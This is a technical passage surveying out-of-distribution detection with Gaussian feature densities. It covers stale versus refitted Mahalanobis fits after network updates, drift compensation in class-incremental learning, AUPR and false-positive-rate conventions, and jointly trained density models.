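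Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much error remains when the fit is current. They used two residual networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with three sets of unfamiliar images. For each combination of network and image set, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. They called it an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. They attributed its remaining errors to indistinguishable features. A linear classifier is not a strict upper limit, because a curved boundary might do better, but its errors are still informative because it was trained on the unfamiliar images.

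The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The largest of twelve networks in a further comparison was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on a huge image collection. Indistinguishable features in this network still caused an error above 5%, measured as the shortfall from a perfect AUROC. In a small, extreme example, Li and colleagues trained a residual network to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7, barely above chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. Refitting the Gaussians would not remove this overlap, which is called feature collapse.

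Li and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant features, the uninformative directions that add noise to the Mahalanobis distance, worsen detection. They computed principal directions from familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

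An engineer can't repair a detector this way, because the best directions depend on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. In one of the transformers, the directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the other two sets. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel uninformative directions using only familiar data, improved detection in the transformers little or not at all.

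Li and colleagues also showed that a better fit can be a worse detector. They took the Gaussians fitted to a residual network's ImageNet features and shrank the shared covariance in steps towards the identity matrix. At each step, the density of held-out familiar images fell and AUROC on the unfamiliar images rose. Someone who chose the amount of shrinkage by held-out density, an otherwise sensible rule, would have picked the worst detector in this series.

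One of their examples shows why. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian centred at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 85.5. A Gaussian centred far to the left fits very badly, but it ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which gives 92.1. It scores higher only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be on the right. A stale fit can beat a refit on a particular test set through the same kind of luck.

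Li and colleagues prove that no density fitted to a given set of features can correct certain errors. But the size of those errors varies widely between networks, and they recommend extensive pre-training as a partial remedy. Their results therefore support a narrower conclusion more firmly than the one they draw, that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar ones.

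### Networks trained on one kind of image

Fine-tuning can create this kind of fault. Yang, Kar and colleagues (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026) studied networks trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides, satellite images or photographs of food. The classes in such a dataset share a general appearance, so training tends to discard the features that distinguish a tissue slide from a satellite image, because they don't reduce the training loss.

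They measured this with the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If nine directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is 9. Their residual network had 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. On the other two datasets, the images within a class varied much more, and the effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and 13 times for household waste.

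They tested two kinds of unfamiliar image: classes held out from the same dataset, and images from other domains. The table shows the share of familiar images that the Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged as unfamiliar at the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight datasets. Lower values are better.

| Network | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning | 1.09% | 81.21% |
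| DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| Residual network after fine-tuning | 25.55% | 70.12% |

The first two rows use the same transformer architecture and starting weights. Fine-tuning made the detector about twenty times worse at excluding false alarms on images from other domains and somewhat better on new classes within the domain. Each row uses Gaussians fitted to that network's own features, so stale fits did not cause the difference. If detection fell like this after an update, refitting the Gaussians would not help.

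A low effective rank can be a sign of the problem, and checking it requires no unfamiliar images, but it does not mean that detection has failed completely. Yang and colleagues argue theoretically that distance scores lose sensitivity when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs have little variation outside the class directions. But in 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed datasets, unfamiliar inputs had more of this variation than familiar ones, so some signal remained. On the residual network, the Mahalanobis score was the best of the eight they tried for detecting images from other domains.

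### When the best score depends on the network

Refitting keeps the same scoring rule, but a different rule may work better after the network is updated. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared detectors on convolutional networks trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They found that the learned feature space "largely determines" how well detection works. For strongly unfamiliar images, scores based on class geometry did best on the convolutional networks, while the best scores on the transformer included ones that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

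To test the link with the features, the study measured how close each network was to neural collapse, in which the classes form tight and evenly spaced clusters. Detector rankings tended to be similar on networks with similar measurements, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 across the four training setups. This relationship was good enough to choose detectors for a new network of a related type. A rule built from measurements on one convolutional architecture gave each network of another architecture a shortlist of about eight of the 22 detectors. On near-OOD images, the shortlist's average loss relative to the best detector was 0.93, compared with 2.08 for always using the same detector. A random shortlist of the same length scored 1.46, so about half of the gain came from having several detectors to choose from.

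The rule did not carry over reliably to transformers or to networks pre-trained without labels. The correlations do not prove that the geometry causes the differences, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not vary the degree of collapse on its own. Still, an engineer who changes the training method in an update should compare several detectors after the refit instead of testing only the old score with new parameters.

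### A score that does worse than chance

A fit that matches the current network can also reverse the ranking, scoring unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained networks on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One network classified recordings as normal or abnormal, using the TUAB dataset of more than 2,300 people. Another distinguished healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, using the CAUEEG dataset of 1,122 people. They fitted class means and a shared covariance to the trained networks' features, altered the test recordings in controlled ways, and measured how well the Mahalanobis distance told the altered recordings from the originals. The table shows the AUROC.

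| Change to the recording | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Measure every channel against one electrode at the top of the head | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| Shuffle all the channels | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Remove frequencies below 2 Hz | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 28.5 | 15.3 |

Removing low frequencies made the recordings score as more familiar than the originals, and the stronger filter made the error worse. The weights had not changed since the fit, so the Gaussians still matched the network. Reversing the score would not help, because it would lower the AUROC for the changed electrode from 92.5 to 7.5.

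Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the reversal. It may occur because filtering removes much of the signal's strength, which produces weaker activations and shorter feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that short vectors received small distances in some image networks. Artificially shortening the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it. Comparing vector lengths before and after filtering would test whether the same thing happens with brain recordings.

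This case also shows why it helps to test many kinds of change separately. Averaging the results across all of Bomatter and Gouk's alterations would have hidden a failure that might matter in a hospital, where a technician can easily choose the wrong filter setting.

### A fair drift test

An experiment to measure how much a stale fit worsens detection, and whether a learned gate avoids this problem, needs one backbone and one update. It should use the same images to compare the three Gaussian scores described earlier (original, stale and refitted) with two versions of the gate on the updated network, one unchanged and one retrained after the update.

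A fair comparison needs both a retrained gate and a frozen one. A gate is fitted to particular features, as the Gaussians are, so it could also become stale if frozen. Comparing a retrained gate with stale Gaussians would favor the gate, because only the gate would have been trained on the new features. The retrained gate should be compared with the refitted Gaussians, and the frozen gate with the stale ones. Mohammed and colleagues also trained their full method, but not the baselines, with synthetic outliers, so the test should include a gate trained without them.

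The simplest update is further training on new images of the same classes. Adding classes is more realistic for some uses, and *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for detection in networks that learn classes in stages, could supply the setting because it already separates near-OOD from far-OOD results. But a new class stops being unfamiliar once the network learns it, so the unfamiliar test images must exclude every class that the network learns at any stage.

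For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 could be the near-OOD set, with SVHN and a collection of textures as far-OOD sets. Results should be reported separately for each set, because the groupings are partly a matter of choice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted datasets by their distance from the familiar images in another network's feature space and placed SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR-10. The thresholds should be set using only familiar images.

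Two controls would catch software mistakes. The first is an "update" that leaves the weights unchanged, so all the Gaussian scores should agree afterwards. The second multiplies the features by a fixed invertible matrix and adjusts the final layer to cancel it, so every prediction stays the same. With plain averages and no length normalisation, refitting must then restore the original AUROC, apart from rounding error, however badly the stale fit performs.

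The update should be run several times from the same starting network with different random seeds. Within each run, all the scores use the same images, so the differences between them are more precise than the scores themselves. If the stale fit does much worse than the refit on near-OOD images but about equally well on far-OOD ones, that would support the claim by Mohammed and colleagues about which inputs drift affects. If the refit matches the retrained gate, drift is no reason to prefer a gate. If both do worse than the original detector, the update has probably made the features worse. Training the oracle classifier of Li and colleagues on the features from before and after the update would help confirm this.

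### Why AUPR needs a stated positive class

An AUPR from such a test is hard to interpret without knowing which group is positive. A random detector's precision equals the share of positives, so with 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN test images, chance is about 28% if CIFAR-10 is positive and about 72% if SVHN is. An AUPR of 60% is therefore well above chance with CIFAR-10 as the positive group, but below chance with SVHN.

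The choice of positive class also changes the AUPR of a detector that works. In the earlier example, two OOD images scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID images scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With OOD as positive, images are taken from the highest score down, and the precision is 1 at the first OOD image and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 83%. With ID as positive, images are taken from the lowest score up, and the precisions at the three ID images are 1, 1 and 3/4, for an average of 92%. The ranking and the AUROC of 83% are the same either way. With equal numbers of OOD and ID images, chance AUPR would be 50% under both conventions, but the detector's two AUPR values could still differ.

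On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mohammed and colleagues report an AUPR of 92.59 for GEM-FI and 85.54 for DAEDL. They state that they treated out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as the positive class, but the DAEDL figure treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so the two may not be directly comparable. If the GEM-FI figure does treat OOD inputs as positive, it covers 73% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while DAEDL's covers 80%.

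However, they appear to have misstated the convention. Several older baselines in the same table score between 43 and 54 on SVHN, which would be far worse than chance with OOD as positive but well above chance with ID as positive. GEM-FI's AUPR of 92.59 would also be surprisingly low with SVHN as positive. Under that convention, Lee and colleagues' softmax baseline reached an AUPR of 93.96 on the same pair with an AUROC of only 89.88, and GEM-FI has a higher AUROC (the paper gives both 93.65 and 95.09). This comparison is not proof, because detectors with the same AUROC can have differently shaped curves. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, and it also favours GEM-FI over DAEDL.

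False positive rates have the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass. Yang and colleagues set it to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs flagged. Suppose both sets of scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. The same detector has a false positive rate of 25% by the first definition and 61% by the second.

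## Refitting or correcting the Gaussians after the network changes

How to correct outdated Gaussians depends mainly on which images are still available. If the engineer still has the training images, refitting takes little compute and completely removes the mismatch between the Gaussians and the new features. During training, moving estimates of the means and covariances can keep the Gaussians nearly current. Without the old images, the engineer has to infer from other images how the means and covariances have changed, or prevent the features from changing.

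### Refitting on the training data

A refit repeats the original procedure on the updated network. It runs the training images through the network once, computes the averages, and factorises each covariance matrix. The forward pass takes nearly all the time. An 18-layer residual network needs about half a billion multiplications for one small CIFAR image, while adding that image's 512 features to a covariance takes about a quarter of a million. A Cholesky factorisation writes the covariance as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and gives both the squared distances and the determinant. For 512 features, it takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to process one image.

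Training takes far more computation than a refit, because each pass over the data also runs backwards through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. After 200 passes of training, a refit adds less than 0.2% to the total computation. Keeping the feature vectors in memory (about 100 megabytes for CIFAR-10) avoids a second forward pass to compute the log densities of the training images.

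Those log densities are needed because the old rescaling limits and threshold no longer apply. Suppose an update multiplies all 512 features by 1.1. Refitting the Gaussians restores every Mahalanobis distance, as it does after any invertible affine change, but each log density is 512 × ln 1.1, or about 49 nats, lower than before the update. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian class, the lowest and highest training log densities were 135 nats apart, and an average image had a density factor s(x) of 0.54. With refitted Gaussians and the old limits, that image's factor would fall to 0.18. A log-density threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images before the update would flag about 92%.

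The new threshold should come from familiar images that were not part of the fit. With 1,000 such images, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate will usually produce an actual rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

A small sample of the old images is enough for a rough refit. With 20 images for each of 100 classes and 512 features, the error in each class mean adds about 26 to the average squared distance, which is less than the distance's usual standard deviation of 32. Twenty images are too few to estimate a separate covariance for each class, but all 2,000 together are enough to estimate a shared one. If the true eigenvalues of the shared covariance were all 1, the estimated ones would range from about 0.2 to 2.3, so the estimate would need some shrinkage.

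### Moving estimates while training continues

Some training methods use a density while the weights are still changing, and a full refit after every step would be far too slow. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains object detectors partly on artificial outliers drawn from the edges of the class Gaussians. To keep the Gaussians current, it stores a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. Each training step adds the features of the latest objects and drops the same number of old ones. The method then computes the class means and a shared covariance from the queues.

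The queue held 1,000 objects per class for PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 300 per class for a set of driving scenes in which some classes were rare.

A queue always lags behind the network because its vectors were computed with earlier weights. If a class appears b times per step and its queue holds Q vectors, their average age is Q/(2b) steps. Suppose each of 512 features drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per step, and each step uses 128 images from equally common classes. The table shows two sources of error in the class mean, each measured as a length across all 512 features, in standard deviations.

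| Classes | Queue per class | Average age | Error from lag | Error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 39 steps | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 390 steps | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 39 steps | 0.9 | 2.3 |

A queue length that works for common classes can therefore be much too long for rare ones. Drift also makes the class look wider than it is. In the second row, a covariance estimated from that queue alone would have about 27 times the true variance along the direction of drift, so an input 10 true standard deviations from the queue's mean in that direction would appear to be about 2 away.

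An exponential moving average updates the Gaussians without storing feature vectors. At each step, it multiplies the old estimate by 1 − η and adds η times the estimate from the current images. A small η averages over more images but gives more weight to features from earlier versions of the network.

Du and colleagues varied the queue length but did not measure the lag. They used noisy copies of familiar images as the unfamiliar inputs. AUROC was 77.04 with 50 objects per class, 80.20 with 200, 77.68 with 400 and 83.41 with 1,000. Because it did not rise steadily, random variation between runs probably accounts for part of the difference. AUROC also depended on when they began using the Gaussians. It was 83.41 when they started at step 12,000 of 18,000 and 78.55 when they started at step 2,000. They attribute the lower score to features that did not yet separate the classes well.

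At test time, VOS scores inputs with a small trained output instead of the Gaussian density, so the lag in the Gaussians affects only the artificial outliers. If the density itself is the score, the engineer should still fully refit the Gaussians when training ends.

### Shifting the stored means

Privacy rules or storage limits can force an engineer to delete the old images. Researchers study this situation as exemplar-free class-incremental learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages, called tasks, and the engineer may keep only summaries of the earlier classes, such as their means and covariances. After each task, the engineer still has the old and new weights and can run the new classes' images through both versions of the network to measure how far their features have drifted.

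Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, use these drifts to move the old class means. Their method (SDC) assumes that inputs with similar features drift in similar ways:

1. For each new image, subtract its old features from its new ones to get its drift.
2. Give the image a weight of exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from its old features to the stored class mean.
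3. Take the weighted average of the drifts and add it to the stored mean.

The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Yu and colleagues used 0.2 or 0.3 with feature vectors scaled to length 1.

For example, suppose an old class has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on a single feature. Training on new classes then multiplies every feature value by 1.5. There are three new images, and σ is 1.

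| Old feature | New feature | Drift | Distance from the stored mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.607 |

The weighted average drift is (0.011 × 0.5 + 0.135 × 1.0 + 0.607 × 1.5) / 0.753 = 1.40, so SDC moves the mean from 4 to 5.40. This is below the true new mean of 6 because the drift grows with the feature value, and none of the new images had a value as high as the old class mean.

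Yu and colleagues tested SDC on 200 bird species, learned in six tasks, with a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. With ordinary fine-tuning, SDC raised the average accuracy after the last task from 37.4% to 49.3%. A network frozen after the first task did slightly better, at 50.3%. A penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks gave 54.2% without SDC, so limiting the drift did more than correcting for it afterwards. Combining the penalty with SDC gave the best result, 56.4%.

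### Learning a map from old features to new ones

A weighted average of drifts can only shift a mean. In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) train a small map that predicts an image's new features from its old ones. They fit it to the new images by minimising the squared error, then apply it to each stored mean. In the example above, a line through the origin with a slope of 1.5 fits all three images exactly and moves the stored mean from 4 to its correct value, 6.

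The table compares the two corrections by accuracy on all classes after the last task. The networks learned each dataset in ten equal tasks, using a training loss that discouraged changes in the old outputs.

| Correction to the stored means | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| SDC | 40.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Learned map | 45.4% | 34.2% | 51.4% |

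SDC barely helped here, probably because a small first task leads to larger and more complicated drift. The learned map was about as accurate as recomputing each mean from 20 stored images per class. A purely linear map worked best. A two-layer network can represent more kinds of drift but reached only 43.7% on CIFAR-100.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also recomputed the old means from all the old training images, which recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. So the features still held most of the information that separates the old classes, and outdated means caused much of what looked like forgetting. The learned map did worse than recomputing the means because it was trained only on new classes, which may drift differently from old ones. Errors can also build up, since each task applies another estimated map to means that earlier maps have already moved.

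Fitting the map requires no labels, so an engineer who has lost the original training set could fit it on any unlabelled images that resemble that set. Such images may be more informative about the old classes than images of new classes.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) groups these corrections into one family, whose methods either translate the stored means or pass them through a learned map. Newer methods are mostly attempts to get better evidence about the regions where the old classes lie. Adversarial drift compensation (2024) alters new images until the old network places them near an old class mean, then measures how far their features drift. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) draws artificial feature vectors from each stored Gaussian and shifts each one by the drift of the most similar current images. This resembles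 SDC, but each artificial vector gets its own shift, so the class can change shape as well as position.

In some directions the new images hardly vary, so they contain almost no information about the drift there. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) handles this with an affine map, fitted by ridge regression with a penalty on departures from the identity matrix. Let zᵢ be the old features of a new image and δᵢ its drift, both with their averages subtracted. The matrix of the map is then:

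A = I + (∑ᵢ δᵢzᵢᵀ) (∑ᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In directions where the new images vary a lot, λ has little effect and A follows the observed drift. In directions where they do not vary, A equals the identity, so the map applies only an overall shift. *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), which works with time series, also starts its learned map at the identity. Defaulting to the identity is cautious, but it can leave errors in the directions where a Gaussian density is most sensitive to drift.

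### Correcting the covariances

Moving the mean is not enough if the spread of the class has changed too. In the example, the class's standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5. The table shows the results for real members of the class under each version of the stored Gaussian. The last column is the share that falls more than 1.96 stored standard deviations from the stored mean, which would be 5% if the stored Gaussian matched the class.

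| Correction | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Mean squared distance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 6.25 | 51% |
| Mean shifted by SDC | 5.40 | 1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| Mean moved by the learned map | 6 | 1 | 2.25 | 19% |
| Mean and spread both moved by the map | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 5% |

An affine map with matrix A turns a covariance S into ASAᵀ, the same covariance a refit would give. A non-linear map has no such formula, so *Task-recency bias strikes back* (Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues, 2024) uses sampling. Its method, AdaGauss, trains a small adapter network on the new images, draws 10,000 points from each stored Gaussian, passes them through the adapter, and computes a new mean and covariance from the results.

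They classified images using the stored Gaussians and switched off the corrections one at a time. The table shows accuracy after the last of ten tasks.

| What AdaGauss corrects | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 46.1% | 51.1% |
| Means only | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| Covariances only | 24.6% | 23.9% |

The means matter far more than the covariances for accuracy, but Gaussians that classify well can still give poor densities. Rypeść and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions through their log densities, to measure how far the stored Gaussians were from the true feature distributions. AdaGauss reduced this divergence by about 72% relative to an earlier method that corrects only the means. This reduction is more relevant to a density score than the three points of accuracy.

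AdaGauss also has to handle nearly singular covariances. The features of early tasks varied in fewer directions than those of later tasks, so dividing by the tiny variances made distances to early classes too large. A detector with this fault would flag images from old classes too often. To prevent this, AdaGauss adds a loss term that encourages the features to vary in every direction, and an extra layer that reduces the number of features to 64. The loss term reduced the ratio of the largest covariance eigenvalue to the smallest from about 120,000 to about 84.

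Later methods also correct the covariances. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) shifts the means in the style of SDC and calibrates the covariances. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) alters new images to resemble each old class and fits a separate matrix W for each class. It then replaces the class's covariance S with WSWᵀ, which is simpler and faster than sampling.

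The confidence scale still needs to be corrected separately, because the engineer no longer has the images that set its old limits. If one affine map describes the drift accurately, the images aren't needed, because both limits fall by ln |det A|, as they would after a refit. Setting new limits from samples of the corrected Gaussians is riskier. Müller and Hein found that real features in some networks have far more extreme values than a Gaussian does, so the sampled minimum would be too high and too many familiar images would get s(x) = 0.

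### Freezing the backbone

The other way to keep old Gaussians valid is to stop changing the features. *FeCAM* (Goswami, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains the backbone on the first task only and then freezes it. To add a class later, it runs the class's images through the frozen network and computes the mean and covariance of their features. The features of old classes never drift, so their Gaussians need no correction.

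On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FeCAM took 6 minutes to add the classes from all the later tasks, compared with 44 minutes for a method that also freezes the backbone but retrains a classifier. After the last task, FeCAM needed 106 megabytes of storage, while methods that keep 2,000 old images needed 312.

The drawback is that the backbone never learns features for the new classes, so their images spread more widely and less evenly in feature space than those of the classes it was trained on. Goswami and colleagues partly compensate by taking the square root of each feature, which makes the distributions less skewed, and by rescaling each covariance so that its diagonal entries are all 1. Together with shrinkage, these changes raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 14.6% to 62.1%. However, the rescaled distance is no longer measured in the class's own standard deviations. It is suitable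 for choosing between classes, but an engineer who wants a density should keep the original variances.

Freezing the network works only if the features learned in the first task are good enough. FeCAM's final accuracy was 62.1% with 50 CIFAR-100 classes in the first task and 48.1% with 20. Gomez-Villa and colleagues started with 10 classes and got 33.1% from FeCAM, compared with 45.4% from a changing backbone with the learned map. The later tasks also differed in number and size, so these figures show only roughly how much the first task matters.

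Extensive pre-training can replace a large first task. With a vision transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, FeCAM averaged 85.7% accuracy over ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Training on all the classes together gave 90.9%. But when Rypeść and colleagues split the bird species into ten tasks and started from a residual network pre-trained on ImageNet, FeCAM reached 40.2% and AdaGauss 55.8%. The starting network evidently lacked features needed to tell similar species apart.

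### Evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs

SDC, the learned map, AdaGauss and FeCAM were designed to preserve classification accuracy, and their main experiments measure that. Fewer studies measure detection in networks that learn classes in stages. *OpenCIL* combined four incremental learning methods with 15 detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 450 combinations on CIFAR-100, using the classes that each network had not yet learned as the unfamiliar inputs.

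The benchmark by Gupta and colleagues comes close to testing a stale fit. After each task, they add the new classes' statistics to the Mahalanobis detector without recomputing the old ones, so when the features drift, the fit is out of date for all but the newest classes. The detector performed substantially worse than softmax confidence and other scores based on the network's outputs in almost all settings. They suggest that it is more sensitive to changes in the features.

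This fits the theory, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from stale Gaussians. Kim and Yoon found that the plain Mahalanobis distance scored about 12 AUROC points worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 even with a current fit. Separating the effect of stale Gaussians from the weakness of the distance itself would require refitting the Gaussians on the same updated networks. Several of the learning methods kept 2,000 old images (20 per class by the end), which would have been enough for a rough refit with a shared covariance.

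Freezing the backbone does not protect every kind of detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) used a frozen vision transformer, trained only a classifier and small sets of added inputs called prompts, and stored no old images. Even a classifier built to resist forgetting separated unfamiliar images less well from classes it had learned early than from recent ones. The classifier had kept changing, and its confidence on old classes had suffered.

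Their remedy makes the classifier respond more narrowly around older classes and multiplies its confidence by a measure of how closely an image matches any earlier task. On the bird species in five tasks, this raised AUROC from 79.30 with an ordinary linear classifier to 86.42. They rule out scores based on feature geometry because these typically need all the old training data. Methods that search for nearby training images do need that data, but a Gaussian score needs only stored means and covariances. Their system already computes features from the frozen transformer without any prompts, and Gaussians fitted to those features would never become outdated.

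## Training the features and the density together

Freezing the backbone keeps a density valid by preventing the features from changing. Joint training instead updates the features and the density with the same loss. This lets the density influence what the network learns, so the network can learn features that suit it. Mohammed and colleagues point out that a density fitted after training cannot influence the features.

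### Posterior Networks

In the design by Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, an encoder network turns each input into a short feature vector z, and a separate normalising flow for each class gives the density at z. The Dirichlet parameter of class k is:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · qₖ(z)

Here Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, and qₖ(z) is the density of that class. The product is a pseudo-count, roughly the number of examples of class k that the network has seen near z. For a given input, the training loss is the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, minus a small multiple of the distribution's entropy:

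ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λH

Here, y is the correct class, α₀ is the sum of the parameters, H is the entropy, λ is 0.00001, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 training images each of cats and dogs. The last column leaves out the tiny entropy term.

| Where the features lie | Cat density | Dog density | Parameters | Probability of cat | Loss if it is a cat |
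|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the cats | 0.050 | 0.001 | 51, 2 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Where cats and dogs overlap | 0.020 | 0.020 | 21, 21 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Far from both | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving a cat image's features to where the cat density is high and, at the same time, raising the cat density where the features already are. Each density must integrate to 1, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. An ordinary evidential network has no such limit and can output large total evidence in regions with no training data.

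Training can stall if the features start where every density is practically zero. The pseudo-counts there barely change when the features move slightly, so the encoder gets almost no gradient. Charpentier and colleagues use batch normalisation to reduce this risk, since it keeps the features in a standard range. They also found that too many features made the results worse, and that flows generally worked better than mixtures of Gaussians.

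The comparison of joint and separate training used Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example and 11 classes, two of which were held out as unfamiliar. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is calculated with familiar examples as the positive class.

| Version | Accuracy | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and flows trained together | 98.0% | 88.7 |
| Encoder trained first, then the flows | 98.4% | 71.8 |
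| Trained together with ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6% | 82.6 |
| Trained together without flows | 55.4% | 31.2 |

Joint training scored 17 points higher in AUPR than separate training. Flows fitted to outdated features cannot explain the difference, because the separate version kept the encoder fixed while the flows trained. Joint training must have produced features that separated the held-out classes better, or flows that fitted more closely. Training new flows on the jointly trained encoder would help distinguish these explanations. The result comes from a small tabular dataset, and image features may behave differently.

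### Gaussians as the output layer

A network can also use Gaussians in place of its final linear layer. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the logit of class k with a negative squared Mahalanobis distance:

hₖ(z) = −(z − mₖ)ᵀ (LLᵀ)⁻¹ (z − mₖ)

Gradient descent trains the class means mₖ and the matrix L along with the rest of the network. L is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix LLᵀ, which all the classes share.

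The new layer has little effect on its own, because an ordinary linear layer can reproduce the class probabilities of Gaussians with a shared covariance. The classification loss therefore doesn't penalise features for being far from every mean. Wu and colleagues add two terms that depend on this distance:

- For a familiar image of class y, the term −h_y(z) pulls the features towards the class mean.
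- For an image from an auxiliary set of outliers, the term −ln(1 − exp(maxₖ hₖ(z))) pushes the features away from the nearest mean.

The value exp(maxₖ hₖ(z)) lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the confidence that an input is familiar.

However, hₖ is not a log density, because it lacks the determinant term that penalises a Gaussian for being too wide. Without that penalty, widening LLᵀ always reduces the first added term. The classification loss and the outlier term counteract this, but the matrix that balances all three terms may not match the actual spread of the features, so training the Gaussians by gradient descent does not guarantee that they fit.

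The table shows results for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROC averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. The energy loss is an earlier method that trains the network to give outliers low logits and familiar images high ones.

| Output layer | Loss | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Energy | 99.10 | 94.13% |
| Gaussian | Energy | 99.14 | 93.95% |
| Gaussian | Both added terms | 99.16 | 96.38% |
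| Gaussian | Without the pull towards the mean | 74.03 | 90.44% |

Switching to the Gaussian layer raised AUROC by only 0.04. A Mahalanobis distance fitted after ordinary training, without outliers, scored 93.27, so nearly all of the improvement came from the outliers and the losses that use them. The full method improved accuracy more clearly, and its accuracy was also higher than the 95.11% from ordinary training. The comparison does not show whether the trained Gaussians were better than Gaussians refitted to the same features.

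Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, train only the class centres, because they found it too hard to learn the means and variances directly. Their method, HVCM, expands the 2,048 features of a residual network to 8,192 values and splits them into 32 groups of 256. Each class has a learned centre in every group, and the loss pulls an image's values towards the centres of its class. On ImageNet, they add self-distillation, in which the network is trained to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of an image.

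Although HVCM trains the features and the density together, it still recomputes every mean and covariance from the training images when training ends, because the learned centres have moved too often to be reliable. Dividing the values into groups makes the covariances possible to estimate, since an ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, enough for 256 dimensions but not for 8,192. However, the score then ignores how different groups vary together. With 100 classes, there are still 3,200 covariance matrices, with about 105 million distinct entries in total, and Li, Zhou and colleagues name slow inference as the main limitation.

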